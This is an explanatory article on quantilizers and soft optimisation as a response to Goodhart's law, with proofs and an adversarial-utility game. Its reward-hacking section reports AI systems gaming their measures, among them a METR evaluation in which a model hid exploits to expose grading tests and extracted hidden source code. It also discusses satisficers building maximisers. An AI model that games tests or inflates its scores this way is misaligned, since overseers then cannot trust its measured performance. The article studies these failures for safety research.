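# Quantilizers and soft optimisation as a response to Goodhart's law, and when to treat the true preferences as chosen by an adversary

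## Background: imperfect measures, Goodhart's law and the choice between imitating and maximising

Soft optimisation, also called mild optimisation, is a family of methods for building agents that choose well by some measure but limit how hard they pursue it. AI safety researchers proposed it because the measure an agent uses nearly always differs from what its designers want, and an agent that maximises such a measure tends to choose actions for which the measure is least accurate. The best-studied soft optimiser is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the highest-scoring portion of a range of ordinary actions. One argument for it is based on treating the designers' true preferences as if an adversary had chosen them, from all the preferences consistent with what the designers know, to make the agent's choice score badly.

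The problem with imperfect measures is older than AI. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in the United Kingdom, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". If a government notices that two quantities move together and starts steering one to control the other, they tend to stop moving together. Most people know Goodhart's law in a looser wording from a 1997 paper on university audits by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

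### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure with different causes. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguished four of them in 2017, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes them in more detail. A basketball scout who picks players by height can encounter all four.

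In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a measure also selects for the noise in it. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest person at the trial is probably not the best player there. Suppose a trial score equals true skill plus luck, where skill and luck are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. If a player scores 4 points above average, then on average 2 of those points come from skill and 2 from luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart the most fundamental of the effects, since any inexact measure produces it.

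In extremal Goodhart, the measure reaches values so unusual that its ordinary link with the goal breaks down. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play. A geometric example shows that this can happen even when measure and goal go together almost everywhere. Points are scattered on a plane in a bell-shaped cloud, with the measure on the horizontal axis and the goal on the vertical, so that the two tend to rise together. We delete every point outside a circle around the centre, draw a sample from the rest, and keep the point furthest to the right. While the sample is small, drawing more points tends to increase both coordinates of the point we keep. But the rightmost point of the circle is level with the centre, where the goal is only average. As the sample grows without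 limit, the point we keep approaches that rightmost point, and the gain on the goal shrinks to nothing.

Causal Goodhart is the mistake of acting on a measure that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, a coach who puts the team in high-heeled shoes makes the players taller without improving their play. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents learn what the measure is and manipulate it for their own ends, as when players who know the scout prefers tall players lie about their height.

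Soft optimisation is aimed mainly at the regressional and extremal kinds, which the essay *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* groups together as "over-optimization mistakes". Both get worse as selection gets stronger, even if nobody reacts to the measure. Soft optimisation helps more against the extremal kind. Where the only problem is well-behaved noise, as in the trial score, the top scorer is still the best choice, though the scout should expect them to perform less well than they scored. In the circle example, a scout who stopped at a moderate sample would have done better than one who kept going.

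Extremal failures are also hard to predict, because a measure may show no sign of breaking under weak optimisation and then fail abruptly under strong optimisation (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019, *Embedded Agency*). In principle, an agent could handle this by reasoning about its own uncertainty. It would start from a probability distribution over what the designers might want and mark down any option whose high score looks suspicious. Demski and Garrabrant grant that this works if the distribution reflects the real risks well enough. But they worry that a powerful search will find exactly the proposals that score well under that particular distribution, and it is doubtful that any distribution or human judge stays reliable under such strong optimisation.

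(The adversary in the argument for quantilizers is a different character from the lying basketball players. The players exist and respond to the measure. The adversary is a way of assuming the worst about what the designers do not know.)

### The trader and the crash

The standard example is an agent told to make money on the stock market but not told to avoid causing a crash. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, used it in the abstract of the paper that proposed the quantilizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, reprints the abstract.

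The agent's measure is its proxy utility, U, which here is profit. The designers care about the true utility, V, which is profit minus whatever harm the trading does to everyone else. The agent does not fully know V, and the designers may be unable to write it down. The hidden cost of an action, c = U − V, is the amount by which the proxy overstates the action's true utility. It is small or zero for honest trading and enormous for a plan that wrecks the market.

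The last ingredient is the base distribution, γ. This is a trusted distribution over actions, usually something like what a competent person would do in the agent's place, under which the proxy is accurate on average. With made-up figures, in thousands of dollars, the trader's situation might look like this:

| Action | Chance under γ | U | V | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an index fund | 70% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
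| Research companies and buy underpriced shares | 29.999% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Bet on a crash, then set one off | 0.001% | 1,000 | −99,000 | 100,000 |

The hidden cost averages 1 over γ, because a loss of 100,000 comes up once in 100,000 draws. Average profit is about 6.5, so profit is a fair guide to true utility for what people ordinarily do, but a terrible guide for the third row. The designers do not need to know which row is the bad one, or to have filled in the V column. They trust the distribution as a whole, even knowing that it contains a bad action.

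### From imitation to maximising

The most cautious way for the agent to use the base distribution γ is to imitate it, drawing an action from γ without any selection. In the table, this yields an expected true utility of about 5.5. The imitator is about as safe and about as good as the person it copies. It buys the index fund seven times out of ten because people do, even though a better and equally harmless option is available.

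A maximiser takes the action with the highest U. In the table, that action is the crash, which has a true utility of −99,000. Human traders almost never choose it, but this doesn't stop a maximiser, which ignores γ. A maximiser considers actions that one person in 100,000 would choose, or that no person would ever think of, on the same terms as any other.

Soft optimisation lies between imitating and maximising. Demski and Garrabrant describe its aim as "optimize this some, but don't optimize too much". In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) treats imitation and maximising as the two extreme settings of a single method, with the quantilizer at all the settings between them. (Carey writes true performance as an explicit reward plus an unknown implicit one; the implicit reward is the hidden cost with its sign reversed.) In the trader's case, an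 agent between the extremes would choose research much more often than people do and still set off a crash very rarely.

Every point on the range between imitating and maximising involves a trade-off. An agent can beat the people it learned from only by taking some actions more often than they do, and any of those actions might be the one that does huge hidden harm. The theory of quantilizers aims to calculate how fast this danger grows as the agent moves away from γ, and how much profit the agent gets in exchange.

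### Reward hacking in current systems

This matters because AI systems do find the bad rows of the table, and have for a long time. Carey's older examples include a boat-racing agent that circled endlessly to hit the same score boost and never finished the race, and simulated creatures, evolved to walk fast, that grew large legs and then fell over. Researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming when an agent scores highly by a route its designers did not intend.

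Today's AI systems also learn from proxies. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI (Rogero, 2026), lists the common ones: user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code.

A result from June 2026 shows how wide the gap can be. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours when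 METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

Both figures come from the same runs of the same model, and they differ more than twentyfold only because the cheating is treated differently. METR does not regard either figure as a robust measurement, and it notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, though its existence is hard to dispute. Rogero finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but the studies reach different conclusions about whether they cheat more often.

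### Why "good enough" does not restrain an agent

An obvious, easier remedy is to tell the agent to stop when it has done well enough. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for this in 1956, combining "satisfy" and "suffice". Someone who needs to sew on a patch and has a haystack full of needles takes the first needle that will do the job rather than searching for the best one. Simon used the word to describe how people decide when finding the optimum is impossible or too much work.

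Satisficing is flawed as a safety measure because a threshold rules out actions that score too low but not actions that score suspiciously high, where extremal Goodhart is a danger. If the trader's target is 8, research meets it with a profit of 10, but so does the crash, with a profit of 1,000. People who satisfice seldom cause disasters because the first acceptable option they think of is usually an ordinary one. The definition of satisficing doesn't guarantee that a machine will also choose an ordinary option.

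*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) extends this point to agents that can rewrite themselves or build other agents. In general, the expected value of U is at least as high when an agent maximises U as when an otherwise identical agent only satisfices it. So if a satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach its target, giving that plan to a maximiser would reach it too. If a maximiser is simple to make, making one may be the satisficer's easiest acceptable option. The trader with a target of 8 could meet it by launching a program that trades for as much profit as possible, and would then have no reason to switch the program off.

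The title somewhat overstates the argument. As readers objected at the time, a satisficer that can already reach its target has no need to become anything else, and building a maximiser is only one of its options. But one reader, BruceyB, described a case in which becoming a maximiser is the only way to reach the target. An agent with a target of 9 paperclips goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, it is offered 9, but would get 10 by turning them down. A satisficer that wins will accept the 9, so before the toss it can expect only 8.5. A maximiser would turn down the 9 to get 10, which raises the expected number to exactly 9, so the satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

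Other readers suggested capping the utility function, so that profit above the target adds no utility. Armstrong replied that the result is still a maximiser, but with a bounded utility. It will choose the plan most likely to reach the target, and rigging the market may well be more likely to succeed than honest research.

Satisficing lacks a rule for choosing among the options that are good enough. A soft optimiser like the quantilizer uses the base distribution γ to choose, so among high-scoring actions, the ones people would ordinarily take stay likely and the bizarre ones stay rare. MIRI makes the same point about building a maximiser, which can be an excellent way to satisfice. If people in the agent's position would almost never build one, γ gives that action very little probability, and a quantilizer will seldom take it.

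## How a quantilizer chooses and what it guarantees

How often a quantilizer takes a bizarre action depends on q, the fraction of the base distribution γ it chooses from. A 0.1-quantilizer draws at random from the top 10% of γ, ranked by the proxy, and a 0.01-quantilizer draws from the top 1%. Taylor's 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, proves that a quantilizer can do only a limited amount of hidden harm, and that no other strategy gets more proxy utility under the same limit. The proofs are short enough to give in full.

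### Ranking, cutting and drawing

A q-quantilizer chooses an action as follows:

1. Rank all the actions by proxy utility U, best first. Where an action's results are uncertain, U stands for its expected proxy utility.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the probability that γ gives each action, until the total reaches q.
3. Draw one action from this top portion, with probability γ(a)/q for each action a.

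Dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to 1. The last action to enter the top portion often straddles the cut-off, in which case only the part of its probability inside the top portion counts. Actions with equal scores can be ranked in any order.

In the stock trader example with q = 0.5, the crash ranks first and has 0.001% of γ's probability. Research ranks second with 29.999%, which brings the total to 30%. The top half therefore includes 20 of the index fund's 70 percentage points. Dividing by 0.5 doubles these shares, so the quantilizer sets off a crash 0.002% of the time, does research 59.998% of the time and buys the index fund the other 40%.

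q is a fraction of the probability, but it's easy to misread it as a fraction of the list of actions. *Explained Simply Quantilizers*, an introduction for newcomers, describes ranking the actions and picking randomly from the highest fraction, without mentioning their probabilities. One reader replied that their children earn points for trying new foods, and the family often argues about which trivial changes to an old food make it a new one. The reader asked whether a superintelligence could similarly fill the top of the list with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan.

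The fraction q is a share of the probability in the trusted distribution γ, not a share of the list of plans. The trader's list has only three entries, so the top third of the list would be the crash itself. If we split the crash into a thousand slightly different crashes, they still share 0.001% of the probability, and the quantilizer is no more likely to choose one of them. The protection comes entirely from how rarely γ produces such plans, so it matters a lot where γ comes from.

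An agent can approximate a 0.1-quantilizer without a complete list of actions by drawing 1,000 actions from γ, scoring them, and choosing at random among the best 100.

At q = 1 the top portion is the whole of γ, so the quantilizer imitates γ. As q shrinks towards zero, the top portion narrows until only the highest-scoring action is left. For the trader this happens once q falls to 0.001%, and the quantilizer then sets off the crash every time. Unlike an unrestricted maximiser, however, a quantilizer at any q can choose only from the support of γ, meaning the actions to which γ gives some probability.

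### The limit on expected cost

Quantilizing makes some actions more likely than they were under γ, but only by a limited factor. An action wholly inside the top portion goes from probability γ(a) to γ(a)/q. The action at the cut-off gets at most that much, and everything lower down gets nothing. So for every action,

π(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

In other words, the density ratio π(a)/γ(a) is never more than 1/q.

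Now let c be any cost that is zero or positive for every action. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all the actions:

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the expected cost of drawing from γ, which completes the proof. In MIRI's examples, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times.

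This argument doesn't depend on the proxy U, so the limit holds even if U ranks every harmful action above every harmless one. Designers also don't need to know what the harm is, because the inequality is true of every non-negative cost. They do need a reason to think that the average cost under γ is small. If that average is at most k, the cost budget, then the quantilizer's expected cost is at most k/q. Since true utility is proxy utility minus hidden cost, the quantilizer's expected true utility is at least its expected proxy utility minus k/q.

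The figure k/q is a ceiling, and the real cost may be far lower. If the only harmful action has a mediocre proxy score, a 0.1-quantilizer leaves it out of the top portion and incurs no cost at all. (The ceiling also applies to a single choice. Over a long run of choices, harm can come from the combination, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.)

### One action sets the worst case

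The same reasoning applies to any strategy. A strategy's largest density ratio, t, is the largest factor by which it multiplies the probability of any action under γ. Its expected cost is at most t times that of γ.

For some costs it is exactly t times as high. To see this, find the action a* whose density ratio is t and put the entire cost there. Let c(a*) = k/γ(a*), and let every other action cost nothing. Under γ the expected cost is γ(a*) × k/γ(a*), which is k, so this cost fits the budget. Under the strategy it is

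π(a*) × k/γ(a*) = t × k.

The worst-case cost of a strategy is therefore exactly t × k, and it depends on a single action. A strategy might copy people faithfully in nearly everything, but if it takes one action a thousand times more often than they do, its worst-case cost is a thousand times theirs.

If a strategy ever takes an action outside the support of γ, its worst-case expected cost has no limit, because that action's cost can be as large as we like without changing the average under γ. This applies to a maximiser whenever the highest-scoring action is one that no person would take. The profit-maximising trader's worst case is finite, because people do occasionally cause crashes. Its density ratio for the crash is 100,000, so an average hidden cost of 1 under γ becomes an expected cost of 100,000 in the worst case.

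### Getting the most from a capped ratio

Limiting the worst case therefore requires a cap on the density ratio. Many strategies obey a cap of 1/q. Imitation does, and so does drawing at random from the worst tenth of γ when the cap is 10. A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* wrote that only a quantilizer can keep within such a limit for every possible goal, which is too strong. The quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility of all the strategies that obey the cap.

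In the proof, the cap limits the probability of each action a to at most γ(a)/q. We get the highest average score under this limit by filling the best action up to its cap, then the next best, and so on until no probability is left. This procedure produces exactly the quantilizer.

To prove that nothing beats it, write Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, and S(a) for the probability under some other strategy that obeys the cap. Let M be the proxy utility of the action at the cut-off. The quantilizer's lead in expected proxy utility is

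Σ (Q(a) − S(a)) × U(a) = Σ (Q(a) − S(a)) × (U(a) − M).

Subtracting M doesn't change the total, because Q and S each sum to 1 and so the extra terms cancel.

- For an action above the cut-off, U(a) is at least M. Q(a) is already at the cap, so S(a) cannot be larger. Neither factor is negative.
- For the action at the cut-off, U(a) − M is zero.
- For an action below the cut-off, U(a) is at most M, and Q(a) is zero, so S(a) cannot be smaller. Neither factor is positive, and their product is therefore zero or more.

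No term is negative, so the lead isn't either.

Together with the worst-case result, this supports the claim that quantilizers are optimal. For any strategy whose largest density ratio is t, a quantilizer with q = 1/t has a worst-case cost no higher and an expected proxy utility no lower. So for any strategy, some quantilizer can guarantee at least as much true utility.

A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the work. The idea of keeping an agent close to a trusted way of acting already existed, and developers of language models routinely use a version of it. Taylor's theorem shows that quantilizing is the right way to do this when the designers have a way of acting that they know is safe on average, and know nothing else about the cost except that it is never negative.

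Another reader of the same introduction suggested drawing from actions between the 85th and 95th percentiles rather than from the top 10%, because a proxy is most likely to go wrong at the very top. Both bands contain a tenth of γ, so both have a density ratio of 10 and the same worst case. If the harm could be anywhere, the lower band therefore gives up some proxy utility without improving the worst case. But if the designers have reason to think the harm is concentrated at the extreme top, as extremal Goodhart suggests it often will be, the lower band may well do better. Someone replied to the suggestion that most situations with bad actions at the top would also have bad ones a little lower down. That is a guess about typical cases, and the theorem does not settle it.

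### A thousand actions

Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions, all equally likely under γ, with proxy scores from 1 to 1,000. The action that scores 1,000 causes 1,000 units of harm that the proxy doesn't measure, and the others cause none. The average unmeasured harm under γ is then 1,000 / 1,000 = 1 unit.

A 0.1-quantilizer chooses among the best 100 actions, so it takes the harmful one 1% of the time and its expected harm is 10. A 0.01-quantilizer chooses among the best 10, and its expected harm is 100. The maximiser always takes the harmful action.

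| Agent | Expected proxy utility | Expected hidden cost | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 500.5 | 1 | 499.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 950.5 | 10 | 940.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 995.5 | 100 | 895.5 |
| Maximiser | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Each tenfold increase in selection adds a tenth as much proxy utility as the previous one, and ten times as much cost. Going from imitation to q = 0.1 adds 450 points of proxy utility and 9 of cost, which is a very good trade. Going on to q = 0.01 adds only 45 points of utility and another 90 of cost. The last step, to the maximiser, adds 4.5 points of utility and 900 of cost.

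The gains shrink this regularly because the scores are evenly spaced, and other scores would give a different pattern. But if the proxy has a highest score, the possible gain is finite, while the limit on cost, k/q, keeps growing as q falls. With a fixed budget and a large enough range of actions, more selection makes the guarantee worse past some point.

That point can come immediately. If we divide all the proxy scores by 1,000, so that they run from 0.001 to 1, and leave the hidden cost unchanged, imitation has an expected true utility of about −0.5 and the 0.1-quantilizer about −9. Selecting gains too little to justify any extra risk, so the agent should simply imitate. Whether to quantilize, and how strongly, depends on how the gain in U compares with the cost budget.

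The example also assumes the worst case, in which the harmful action scores highest. If the action with a hidden cost of 1,000 had scored 500, both quantilizers in the table would have avoided it, and so would the maximiser. The guarantee is meant for designers who can't rule out the worst case.

### Why the choice has to be random

A reader of *Explained Simply Quantilizers* asked why the agent should choose at random instead of always taking the action at the 95th percentile. In the example, that action scores 950, almost exactly the 0.1-quantilizer's average score.

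An agent that always takes the same action a has a density ratio of 1/γ(a) for it, here 1,000. If that action, which scores 950, has the hidden cost of 1,000, the agent incurs the full cost every time and does as badly as a maximiser can. Settling for a lower score doesn't protect it, because the designers don't know that the action scoring 950 is safe. The 0.1-quantilizer spreads its choice over 100 actions, and the hidden costs of all 1,000 actions total at most 1,000 under this budget, so its expected cost is at most 10 wherever those costs lie.

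Carey makes the same objection to a more sophisticated family of agents. A common way to combine imitation with optimisation is to add the two objectives together. The agent gets credit for a high proxy score and a bonus for taking actions that people are likely to take, for example by maximising

U(a) + λ log γ(a),

where the weight λ sets how much the bonus counts. This looks like a compromise of the right kind, since a bizarre action loses marks for being rare. But the agent still picks whichever action has the highest total and takes it every time. In the example with 1,000 equally likely actions, every action earns the same bonus, so the bonus changes nothing. The agent takes the harmful action, whatever the weight.

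The stock trader example shows another weakness. With natural logarithms, the trader sets off the crash if λ is below about 89 and buys the index fund if λ is higher. No value of λ makes it choose research, because any bonus large enough to rule out the crash also makes the index fund, the most ordinary action, look better than research. A quantilizer with q = 0.3 does research more than 99.99% of the time. The crash remains possible, but the expected true utility is about 6.7, compared with 5 for the index fund and 5.5 for imitation.

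When the set of actions is finite, the possible loss from a single choice has a limit, because the choice's density ratio is 1/γ(a). But the designers don't control that ratio, and it grows as the number of actions rises and each one becomes less likely under γ. When the actions form a continuous range, such as every possible angle of a steering wheel, γ may give each exact angle a probability of zero. Carey shows that the possible loss then has no limit. In 2019, Carey reviewed the published methods for combining reinforcement learning with imitation. All the methods Carey knew of were variations on this sort of weighted sum, and their designers had not meant them to cope with errors in the reward.

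This criticism applies to a bonus given for each action. If the agent instead receives a penalty based on how far its whole distribution is from γ, as with KL divergence, spreading its choices reduces the penalty, and its best strategy is usually to randomise. Such an agent is also a soft optimiser, but its guarantee differs from the quantilizer's.

### What counts as a cost

All of this assumes that the cost is non-negative. How demanding that assumption is depends on which of two natural interpretations of "cost" we use.

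One is the loss in true utility relative to doing nothing. An action that improves matters has a cost of zero, however much good it does. For the trader, the index fund and research have a cost of zero, and the crash has a cost of 99,000. This cost can't be negative, so the theorem always applies, and the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of drawing from γ. This assures the designers that, on average, the agent leaves things at most k/q worse than if they had never switched it on, but not that it does any good.

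The other reading is the hidden cost used so far, c = U − V. This gives a stronger guarantee, because the designers can count on the proxy utility minus k/q. But c is non-negative only if the proxy never understates an action's true utility, so the proxy may leave out harms but not benefits. Profit arguably fails this test even for an honest trader, whose research may help other investors judge what a company is worth.

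The proof fails without this condition because a hidden benefit can cancel a hidden harm in the average under γ. In the example with 1,000 equally likely actions, the top scorer might have a hidden cost of 10,000 and some mediocre action a hidden benefit of 9,000, which is a cost of −9,000. The average cost under γ is still 1. But the 0.1-quantilizer drops the mediocre action and keeps the harmful one at ten times its former probability, so its expected cost is 100, above the theorem's bound of 10. Increasing the benefit and the harm by the same amount would raise this expected cost without limit while leaving the average under γ unchanged.

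Carey works out how much of the guarantee survives if designers can at least limit the hidden benefits. Suppose no action has a hidden benefit of more than b. Then c + b is never negative, and the original theorem applies to it. The quantilizer's expected value of c + b is at most (k + b)/q, and taking b away again gives

expected cost ≤ k/q + (1/q − 1) × b.

For a 0.1-quantilizer, this limit is 10k + 9b. With k = 1 and b = 9,000, as in the example, it is 81,010, which is useless when no proxy score exceeds 1,000. At q = 1 the extra term disappears, because an imitator keeps the good actions as often as the bad ones.

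This weakness matters most when ordinary behaviour can do great good or great harm. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly if the ordinary actions in γ tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If a person's decisions do great good about as often as great harm, the effects may cancel out on average. A quantilizer that selects from those decisions can multiply the harm by up to 1/q, with no guarantee of preserving the good.

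## The game in which an adversary picks the true preferences

Taylor's theorem shows that a quantilizer is the best strategy under any given cap on the density ratio, but it doesn't determine where to set the cap. Taylor's other argument for quantilizers does, by treating the choice of action as a game between the agent and an adversary who picks the true utility. The agent's best move is a quantilizer, and the same calculation gives the best q. Taylor posted this argument in January 2016, about three months after a post that derived quantilizers from a limit on cost. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page lists both posts and describes the quantilizer as a theoretical tool more than a buildable design.

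### The rules

The agent has a proxy utility U and a base distribution γ. It knows only one thing about the true utility V, which is that U and V differ by at most the cost budget k on average over γ. Writing E_γ for the average over actions drawn from γ,

E_γ[ |U − V| ] ≤ k.

Any V that satisfies this inequality is permitted. The game goes as follows:

1. The agent picks π, its probability of taking each action.
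2. The adversary sees π and picks the permitted V that makes the agent's expected true utility, E_π[V], as low as possible.
3. The agent draws an action from π and gets that action's true utility.

The agent wants the π whose worst case is best. The expected true utility in that worst case is the guaranteed value.

In Demski and Garrabrant's description, the agent treats its utility function as a corrupted copy of the true one. It knows only that the corruption is small on average over ordinary behaviour, not which actions it affects, so it plans as if the corruption were wherever it would do the most damage.

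The adversary is only a planning device. A strategy that achieves some value against the worst permitted V achieves at least that value against every permitted V, including the real one. Engineers sometimes prepare for such an adversary without meaning to. Many reinforcement learning methods maximise a reward minus a penalty for straying from a reference policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that this is mathematically the same as playing against an "imagined adversary" who alters the reward within certain limits.

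The adversary needs limits because an unrestricted one could defeat any strategy, as Carey points out in the February 2019 essay *When to use quantilization*. Carey also gives a reason to set the limit by what happens under γ, which is that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures in a reward function, but ought not to leave out the mistakes they often make themselves.

Real opponents may not respect the limit. Readers of the essay discussed teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. A school could choose a teacher at random from those whose pupils score above some threshold. This works well if the teachers have only a fixed amount of "counterfeit performance" between them, meaning good scores without good teaching. But they might all exploit the test as far as they can, and then nothing would limit the total.

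### How the adversary plays

In the worst case, the adversary never sets V above U, so the hidden cost c = U − V is at least zero for every action. If V were higher than U for some action, lowering it to U would free some of the budget and could only hurt the agent.

The theorem about capped ratios has to assume that hidden costs are never negative. The rules of this game make that assumption unnecessary, because k limits the average size of the error, and a hidden benefit counts towards that average just as a hidden harm does. However, k may have to be much larger as a result. In the earlier example of a hidden cost of 10,000 and a hidden benefit of 9,000 among 1,000 actions, the average hidden cost is 1, but the average size of the error is 19. With k = 19, the limit on a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is k/q = 190, which is above its actual expected cost of 100.

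The adversary now has to decide where to put the hidden cost. Each unit of cost on action a uses γ(a) of the budget and takes π(a) from the agent's expected utility, so the adversary does best by spending the whole budget on the action with the largest density ratio, or by spreading it in any way over actions that tie for the largest. This gives

guaranteed value = E_π[U] − k × max π(a)/γ(a).

The adversary can assign any cost to an action outside the support of γ without using any of its budget, so an agent that gives such an action even a one-in-a-million chance has no guarantee on its expected cost.

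The same gap appears in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026). Liu and colleagues train reinforcement learning agents against an adversary who picks the true reward from all those that have a given correlation with the proxy under a reference policy. The correlation requirement doesn't constrain the reward in situations the reference policy never reaches, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily bad there. They prove a guarantee only for policies that stay within the situations the reference policy reaches.

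### The agent's best reply

Suppose the agent decides that its largest density ratio will be t. The adversary's damage is then fixed at k × t, and by Taylor's optimality theorem the agent's best strategy under that cap is to quantilize with q = 1/t. All that remains is to choose q. If m(q) is the average proxy utility in the top fraction q of γ, the guaranteed value is

m(q) − k/q.

Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, which has a utility of zero. An agent that acts with probability p and otherwise does nothing is guaranteed p times the guaranteed value of acting, so it should always act if that value is positive and never act if it is negative. In the version of the thousand-action example where the scores run from 0.001 to 1 and k is 1, imitation has the best guarantee of any quantilizer, but that guarantee is only −0.5, so the agent should do nothing if that option is available.

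This relies on inaction having a known value that the adversary can't change. That is reasonable for a trader who can leave the money in the bank, but much less so for an agent in charge of a power station, where doing nothing is one of the riskier options.

### Why it pays to randomise

An agent that is sure of its utility function never gains by randomising, because an average of several scores can't be higher than the best of them. But randomising can help an agent that plans for the worst case. *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2016) explains why with a version of the Ellsberg urn, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A player names a colour and draws a ball from an urn containing an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. The player loses $1 if the ball has that colour and wins $1 if it doesn't.

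If the player names red, the worst case is that every ball is red and the player is certain to lose $1. The same is true of blue. But if the player tosses a fair coin to pick the colour, the chance of a match is one half whatever is in the urn, so the expected result is zero. The benefit grows with more colours, and a player who uses a fair 100-sided die to choose among 100 colours loses only 1% of the time, however the urn was filled.

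A second example from Delage and colleagues is closer to the quantilizer's problem. A manager must carry out one of five projects. Each has a good and a bad outcome, nominally equally likely, but the true odds may be worse, subject to a limit on the total error across all five. The best single project guarantees an expected value of $0.50 million. Drawing at random among three of the projects, with probabilities of 47%, 30% and 23%, raises the guarantee to $1.48 million.

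The manager's draw uses uneven probabilities so that an adversary would do roughly the same damage, $0.8 million, by attacking any of the three projects. The project with the widest gap between its outcomes therefore gets the lowest probability. A quantilizer achieves the same balance because every action wholly inside its top portion has a density ratio of exactly 1/q, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one of them over another. Brekelmans and colleagues find that a similar condition holds in their game when neither the agent nor the adversary can improve by changing strategy.

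Delage and colleagues prove that randomising can help beyond the urn and project examples. For any risk measure that evaluates a choice under the worst of the possible probability distributions and meets a mild continuity condition, there is some decision problem in which a random choice does strictly better by that measure than every fixed one. In other problems randomising gains nothing, for example when the manager can put part of the money into each project, because splitting the money has the same effect as choosing at random.

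Randomising works only if the adversary, who knows the agent's probabilities, doesn't know the result of the draw. Delage and colleagues note that a defender in a security game can likewise gain by randomising if the attacker learns only how often the defender makes each choice. If the adversary could see the draw first, it would put a hidden cost of k/γ(a) on whichever action came up, and the agent would be no safer than if it had picked that action deliberately. Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, model a person who believes that nature makes part of its choice before she moves and the rest afterwards. In their model, randomising may remove only part of the effect of not knowing the odds.

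The timing in Taylor's game seems right for an agent with uncertain goals, because what the designers want doesn't depend on which action the agent happens to pick at random.

### Choosing q from the budget

The agent has to choose q to make m(q) − k/q as large as possible.

Let b be the proxy score at the cut-off, and suppose the scores vary smoothly. If the agent widens the top portion by a small amount ε, it lets in actions that score b. The average score falls by about ε × (m(q) − b)/q, and the penalty falls by about ε × k/q². At the best q these two changes are equal, which gives

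q × (m(q) − b) = k.

The left side adds up how far the actions in the top portion score above b, weighted by their probability under γ. The condition is therefore the same as

E_γ[ max(U − b, 0) ] = k.

Rearranging q × (m(q) − b) = k also gives m(q) − k/q = b, so the best quantilizer's guaranteed value equals its cut-off score.

An adversary that moves first can limit every agent by picking a level b and cutting every score above b down to b, so that V is the smaller of U and b. (Outside the support it can set V as low as it likes.) This uses E_γ[max(U − b, 0)] of the budget k, and the adversary lowers b until the budget is used up. No action then has a true utility above b, so no agent can get more than b. The best quantilizer guarantees b even when the adversary moves second, so the value of the game is b whichever side moves first.

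Here the adversary makes true utility rise with the proxy up to b and then stop rising. This is a mild case of extremal Goodhart, but against the best quantilizer it does exactly as much damage as spending the entire budget on one disastrous action in the top portion.

The condition also works when the scores come in steps, although b may then fall between two of them. In the stock trader example, k is 1. If b lies between 5 and 10, only the crash and research score above it, and the condition is

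0.00001 × (1,000 − b) + 0.29999 × (10 − b) = 1,

and the solution is b ≈ 6.7. Research and the crash together make up 30% of γ, so the best q is 0.3. The designers can work this out from γ, U and k alone, without knowing that the crash is the harmful action.

In the example with 1,000 equally likely actions, scores from 1 to 1,000 and k = 1, the agent should draw from the best 45 actions (q = 0.045). This guarantees about 955.8, which is about 15 points more than the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees.

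*When to use quantilization* recommends imitation if every action has the same proxy score, since the agent has nothing to gain by departing from γ. If k is zero, the proxy is exactly right for everything γ might produce, so the agent can maximise within γ's support. Between these extremes, the essay recommends quantilizing when some fairly common actions do substantially better than imitation.

The condition for b implies that imitation is the best quantilizer only if the average score under γ is no more than k above the lowest score in the support. If the gap is any wider, the agent gains by dropping at least a few of the lowest-scoring actions. With a small budget, pure imitation is therefore the best choice less often than the essay's wording might suggest, though the best q may be very close to 1.

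### Evenly spread scores

The formulas become simple if proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under γ. The top fraction q then runs from 1 − q to 1, and its average is 1 − q/2. The guaranteed value is

1 − q/2 − k/q.

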